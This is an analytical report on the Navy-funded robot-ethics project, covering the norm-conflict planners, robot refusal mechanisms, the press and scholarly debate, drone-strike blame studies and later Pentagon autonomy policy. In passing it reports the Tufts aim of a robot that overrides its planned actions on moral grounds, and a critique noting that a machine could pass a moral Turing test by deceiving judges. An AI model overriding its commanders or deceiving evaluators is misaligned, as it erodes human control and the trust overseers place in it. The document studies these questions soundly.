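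Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with a person who wandered between them and made messes. They wrote four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to the robot (200), do not injure people or allow them to come to harm (40,000), and do not interrupt people who are talking (5). With only the cleaning norm, the robot cleaned for as long as it could and stopped to recharge when necessary. It had more to weigh in the other scenarios:

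| Situation | Robot's choice | Cost | Rejected option | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that could damage the robot | Let it evaporate | 2.97 | Vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | Vacuum it | 200 | Leave it for one step | At least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, with the person on the phone | Interrupt with a warning, then leave the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it | 200 |

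The first two choices seem sensible. The last is odder, because the robot leaves broken glass on the floor for good. Discounting limits the penalty for permanent untidiness to 100. With a discount factor of 0.995, the limit would be 200 and the robot would clean up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledged that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

The weights are equally open to question. They make one step of damage to the robot as bad as a 0.5 per cent chance of injuring a person. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose these numbers themselves, and their evidence of success is that the results "matched our intuition" about the right behaviour, as Kasenberg (2018) wrote in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*. The surveys at Brown and Tufts could have supplied a better standard.

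The planner does not consider intention either. It would treat pushing P₃ and switching the trolley alike if both broke the same norms for the same length of time, unless a programmer added a norm against using people as means. Because it minimises a weighted sum, it is also fairly similar to the strict utilitarian calculus that ONR hoped to improve on.

The amount of computation required is a more immediate obstacle. For every ordinary action, the planner considers each combination of norms to keep and suspend, so four norms give 16 combinations and 20 give more than a million. The planner also requires the probability that each action will lead to each result, which is rarely known in advance for a robot in a real building.

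Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, use no weights. If someone says "you must help cook on Monday" and later "you cannot help cook in the morning", in their logic the later statement overrides the earlier one, so helping on Monday morning is forbidden. This works when a person has changed her mind, but it would not help a medic with two duties that are both still in force.

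Kasenberg and Scheutz credit the same ONR grant as the paper on the two simulated agents does, and call it a MURI grant. The grant's number differs from that of the 2014 award, but the Tufts HRI Lab lists their paper under the 2014 project. The grant could be a separate award or the same project under a new number.

### Explicit norms or learned rewards

Many researchers would have a robot learn values by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function, a scoring rule that the observed behaviour seems to maximise. Scheutz's group argued that this is a poor basis for moral behaviour. In Kasenberg's summary, learned rewards may be unable to represent norms with a complicated structure in time, and they are hard for people to interpret. Kasenberg and Scheutz added that one cannot tell from a reward function which norms apply, and that a robot needs to refer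 to norms when it responds to blame. People can also teach a robot an explicit norm in a sentence.

The point about time is weaker than it seems, because a programmer can include the relevant history in the description of the present. A norm such as "Stay silent until the person hangs up" depends on what has already happened, which a score based only on the present moment can miss. Kasenberg and Scheutz add that history by attaching automata to the MDP.

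A better argument for explicit norms is that they could let a robot explain its choices. It could say that it interrupted a phone call to prevent an injury, while a robot with only a learned score could say little more than that interrupting scored higher. In 2018, though, the Tufts planner did not produce such explanations, and Kasenberg listed them as future work.

The group also used learning from behaviour. In 2017 Kasenberg and Scheutz developed a program that searches for a simple norm, written in linear temporal logic (LTL), that explains observed actions better than random behaviour would. Their later paper *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* presented an algorithm that takes a set of norms and infers their weights from what an agent does. This could replace hand-picked weights, but a robot that learned from people who behave badly would learn their priorities too.

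### Declining an order

The 2018 planning tests ran in a separate Java library for MDPs, not in DIARC. DIARC had a more direct role in refusing instructions, a simpler ability that matters a good deal to a military sponsor.

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) presented early work on a mechanism in DIARC for rejecting instructions and explaining the refusal. The mechanism draws on what linguists call felicity conditions. According to EEJournal's *Researchers teaching robots how to best reject orders from humans*, these concern whether the listener, beyond knowing what the words mean, understands a request and can carry it out. Briggs told Scientific American, in *Getting Robots to Say No*, that a robot has to consider more than whether it knows how to obey and is able to. The robot can then explain a refusal by giving the condition that failed.

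Briggs and Scheutz showed the mechanism in a simple interaction between a person and a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* reported that the robot ignored orders that would have led it to harm itself. Self-protection is a modest test of moral competence, though the same mechanism could handle an order to harm someone else. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, a 2021 follow-up by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, covered commands that violate norms or could hurt people, but still described the robots' refusal dialogues as "rudimentary". The Tufts HRI Lab lists the 2015 paper among the project's publications, which is only weak evidence that the grant paid for it.

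How well a robot judges when to refuse depends on how well it understands its surroundings. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a paper from the Tufts laboratory that predates the grant, warned that even a perfect ethical reasoner could behave unethically if faulty perception gave it the wrong facts. The trolley and vacuum-cleaner programs avoided this problem because the researchers supplied the facts. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) addressed part of it in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, where an agent must weigh inconsistent reports from other artificial agents before it can solve an ethical problem. This could help when one robot's sensors fail, but not when every robot makes the same mistake, because their reports would then agree.

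## Press reaction and objections to Navy funding

Most press coverage of the grant drew on an article Tucker wrote for Defense One, a news site about the US military, the week after the universities issued their press releases. Other outlets reused his interviews.

Governments were meeting at the United Nations in Geneva that week to discuss autonomous weapons, and Tucker opened with that debate. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, had called for a moratorium on such weapons a year earlier. Many readers therefore first heard of the project as part of a debate about robots that kill. The timing was probably a coincidence, because ONR had invited proposals in 2012.

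### What the retellings got wrong

Smithsonian magazine's *Can Killer Robots Learn to Follow the Rules of War?* describes a robot that meets a wounded soldier while delivering ammunition, though in the universities' version the robot was carrying medication. The magazine said that machines outside human control would probably stay in non-combat roles for the foreseeable future, but it illustrated the article with military robots from outside the project.

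TheBlaze reported that the Defense Department would build robots with a "preprogrammed moral code". Bringsjord had argued nearly the opposite, that rules written ahead of time would not be enough. Malle had also told Stacey that hoping to build a single moral module in a robot would be "a grave mistake".

IBTimes India made the strongest claim, reporting that the researchers would explore ways to build a robot "with a consciousness, quite like humans". The writer may have confused consciousness with conscience. ONR had not asked for a conscious machine, and Malle and Scheutz had left even a deep self-concept off their list of requirements.

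A more consequential error began with Tucker, who wrote that the US military "prohibits lethal fully autonomous robots". Smithsonian magazine repeated the claim, and IBTimes India extended it to all fully autonomous robots on battlefields. But the Department of Defense's (2012) Directive 3000.09 contains guidelines for reviewing certain autonomous weapons, which would be pointless if the department had banned them all. Breaking Defense later quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He was talking about the 2023 revision, but he also called it "not a major policy change".

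Tucker also wrote, incorrectly, that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two undersecretaries could change the policy. Under the 2012 directive, those officials were to approve individual weapons, while the deputy secretary of defense signed the directive itself. The error does not undermine the complaint Tucker took from Heather Roff, a scholar at the University of Denver, who objected that the military could field an autonomous weapon without a decision by the secretary of defense, let alone the president.

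### Whose ethics, and does the robot care?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and critic of armed drones, told Tucker that he did not think the researchers would end up with a moral robot. Smithsonian magazine printed this as "ever end up", a stronger prediction. Sharkey argued that a moral agent has to understand others and know what it means to suffer. He said a robot with rules of ethics "won't really care" and will follow "a human designer's idea of ethics".

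The point about caring is partly about the meaning of "moral", and the team could concede it, since a Marine with a broken thigh bone benefits from traction whether or not the robot feels anything. But concern for others also makes people notice harms that no rule mentions. A robot without that concern would need another way to notice them, and neither RPI's prover nor the Tufts planner had one.

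Sharkey's point about designers is harder to answer. The researchers themselves picked the weights and thresholds in their demonstrations, so he was right about the systems they built.

Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics* raised a related objection, that the morality of war is too murky and widely disputed to install in a machine. People could not agree even on targeted killing by human-controlled drones. Scheutz had defined the project's norms as those on which people tend to agree, a definition that works fairly well for first aid and library manners but much less well for killing. Reason also suggested that people may have to let truly intelligent robots decide for themselves. That doesn't follow, because deep disagreement about killing is at least as good a reason to leave the decision to people who can be held accountable for it.

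Malle defended the work by arguing that the alternative is worse. He asked Stacey's readers to imagine a robot that looks after their ailing mother but has no norms of politeness, respect or autonomy. He also described a cancer patient begging the robot for more morphine when it cannot reach the supervising doctor. If people build robots with growing decision-making powers and duties of care, he said, "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical". The argument is persuasive if people do give robots those duties, but it does not establish that they should.

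Wendell Wallach, who chaired Yale's Technology and Ethics Study Group and co-wrote the book *Moral Machines*, divided the question into three grades:

- Operational morality, where the operator can foresee every situation the robot may meet and program a suitable response to each.
- Functional morality, where the operator can't always predict the situation, so the robot needs some ethical reasoning of its own.
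- Full moral agency, which Wallach named but did not describe to Tucker.

The Navy project aimed at functional morality. Sharkey's remarks about suffering concern full agency, so he and Wallach disagreed less than the coverage suggests. Wallach supported the research and mentioned the argument that robots might choose better than people because they can consider more courses of action. But he also called the problem "significantly difficult" and was not sure that anyone had an answer.

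### The fear of an extension to weapons

Sharkey did not object to a robot that schedules help for wounded soldiers, and called it a good example. But he worried that the military would extend such a system to weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill.

Bello answered that unarmed robots also face moral choices, such as whom to evacuate or treat first after a disaster. This is true, and it justifies the research without appealing to weapons. But it does not address Sharkey's worry about what the military would do afterwards, and Bello declined to rule out robots in combat zones. As a programme officer for basic research, he could hardly have promised anything about later use.

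Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, welcomed the grant, saying the military was already "rapidly creating systems that will need to make moral decisions". He wanted those decisions made carefully, with full knowledge of what the systems can and can't do. His argument supports research on the problem in general more than it supports any particular method.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, defended the extension that Sharkey feared. He had written in 2007 that robots would not be perfectly ethical in battle but could behave more ethically than human soldiers, because they would follow the rules of engagement to the letter and would not act out of anger, panic or prejudice. He debated Sharkey in Geneva that week. According to Smithsonian magazine, he opposed a ban but was open to a moratorium while researchers found out whether machines could master the rules of war.

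Arkin's case only partly fits the Navy's call. The robot he described is valuable because it is strict and consistent, but ONR was curious about the benefits of human-like variation. A robot that varied as soldiers do would lose part of the advantage Arkin claimed for it.

### The scholars' dispute

One proposal for judging whether a robot's moral reasoning was good enough was a moral Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In the moral version, they discuss right and wrong. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016) that this rewards imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning, and one that copies people might behave worse than it could. Arnold and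 Scheutz argued instead for verification, which requires designers to build reasoning processes that people can inspect and use to reliably predict what the robot will do.

Verification partly answers Sharkey's objection, because an inspector can check a robot's reasoning whether or not the robot cares. But the project's plan for evaluating the robot's explanations might not provide that check. Malle intended to ask people whether they found the explanations convincing, and a convincing explanation may misstate how the robot decided.

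Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenged the premise of arguments like Malle's. Their *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) examined six reasons that researchers give for building artificial moral agents: that they are inevitable, prevent harm, earn public trust, prevent immoral use, reason better than people, and teach us about human morality. They found none of these reasons good enough and argued that commercial development should stop until someone produced a better one. They pointed out that a robot can work in a morally charged place without anyone delegating a moral role to it. Their point, applied to the morphine case, would mean that the hospital should make sure its staff can reach a doctor.

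Adam Poulsen and colleagues replied the same year in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. They did not all accept the six reasons, but they agreed the research was worth doing. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines* (2021), argued that robots in rich social settings will need moral skills and that researchers should continue to develop them responsibly. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since the critics wanted to halt commercial products and Poulsen's group was defending research. The Navy's grant was for basic research, so the critique applies less to the grant than to the practical uses ONR hoped would follow.

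### A missile, a terrorist cell and a child

The grant paid for research on lethal force. *AI in the Sky*, a 2017 paper by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, credits the 2014 award by number. In its scenario, taken from the film *Eye in the Sky*, the military discovers that terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and commanders approve a missile strike, but a child enters the blast zone. The agent in control then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

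In the first study, 720 people recruited online read about a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI without a body. Fifty-one per cent of those who read about the drone, and 29 per cent of those who read about the AI, denied that it could be a moral agent, and the team excluded them from the analysis. Among the rest, 26 per cent thought it wrong for the pilot to cancel and 15 per cent thought it wrong to launch. For the two machines, more people objected to launching (28 per cent) than to cancelling (20 per cent).

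Blame followed the same pattern, though the effects were small. After the researchers removed the general effects of agent and decision, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame (out of 100) for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less. In a second study, which had 549 participants and compared the pilot only with the AI, the differences were 9.6 points in each direction.

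When the team asked what the agent should do, 83 per cent supported launching for the pilot, 83 per cent for the AI and 80 per cent for the drone. The difference therefore doesn't seem to come from people wanting the pilot to launch and the machines to hold back. Malle and colleagues proposed instead that people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, so orders excuse him if he launches and count against him if he doesn't.

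A third study, with 556 people, tested the chain-of-command explanation by changing how independent each agent seemed. When the team called the drone "autonomous" only once, the pattern of blame for the drone no longer differed significantly from that for the pilot. When another group read that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

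Nobody built a weapon for these studies, but their conclusion has an uncomfortable use. Malle and colleagues advised designers who want people to treat artificial agents like human ones to embed them explicitly in social relations and norms. A military that wanted the public to accept autonomous strikes could follow that advice by presenting the machine as a member of the chain of command. The high support for launching is weaker grounds for either alarm or reassurance than it looks, because participants had no reason to doubt that the terrorists and their bombs were real.

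### Policy and money since the grant

The Pentagon reissued its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), effective 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

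A year later, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for the programme closest in subject to the Navy's, in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). ASIMOV is meant to produce benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system would handle it. DARPA chose lethal autonomous weapons as the test case because they are the most demanding one. DARPA will score each benchmark on how many situations it covers, how much the result shifts when details change slightly, and how far researchers can simplify it without losing coverage.

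ASIMOV deals with the weapons Sharkey was worried about, but its contractors are meant to measure systems, not build them. DARPA treats adherence to the commander's intent as central, whereas the Tufts group in the 2014 project wanted a robot that could override its planned actions on moral grounds. Programme manager T. J. Klausutis said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible", when DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December.

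None of the three universities that led the Navy project is among the seven contractors, and DARPA's announcement does not mention the grant. The call set a 24-month term, so the work should be near its end. *REBAR* (2026), a paper on an ethical benchmark for autonomy readiness, acknowledges DARPA funding and probably came out of the programme.

The directive is under revision again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. In late July, *The Pentagon's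 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as forthcoming. The deadline fell on 3 September, and there is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update.

Congress may write some of the safeguards into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would make the 2023 review process law and require human supervision and a way to stop the weapon. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Of these provisions, this is the closest to the Navy's earlier interest in machines that can explain their decisions. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

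CSIS puts the fiscal 2027 request for the Pentagon's autonomous-warfare group at roughly $54 billion, some 7,000 times the reported total of the 2014 grant. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a separate Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners want it operating by 1 October 2027. Their mission statement concerns cheap unmanned systems that the military can build quickly and in large numbers, and does not mention moral reasoning.
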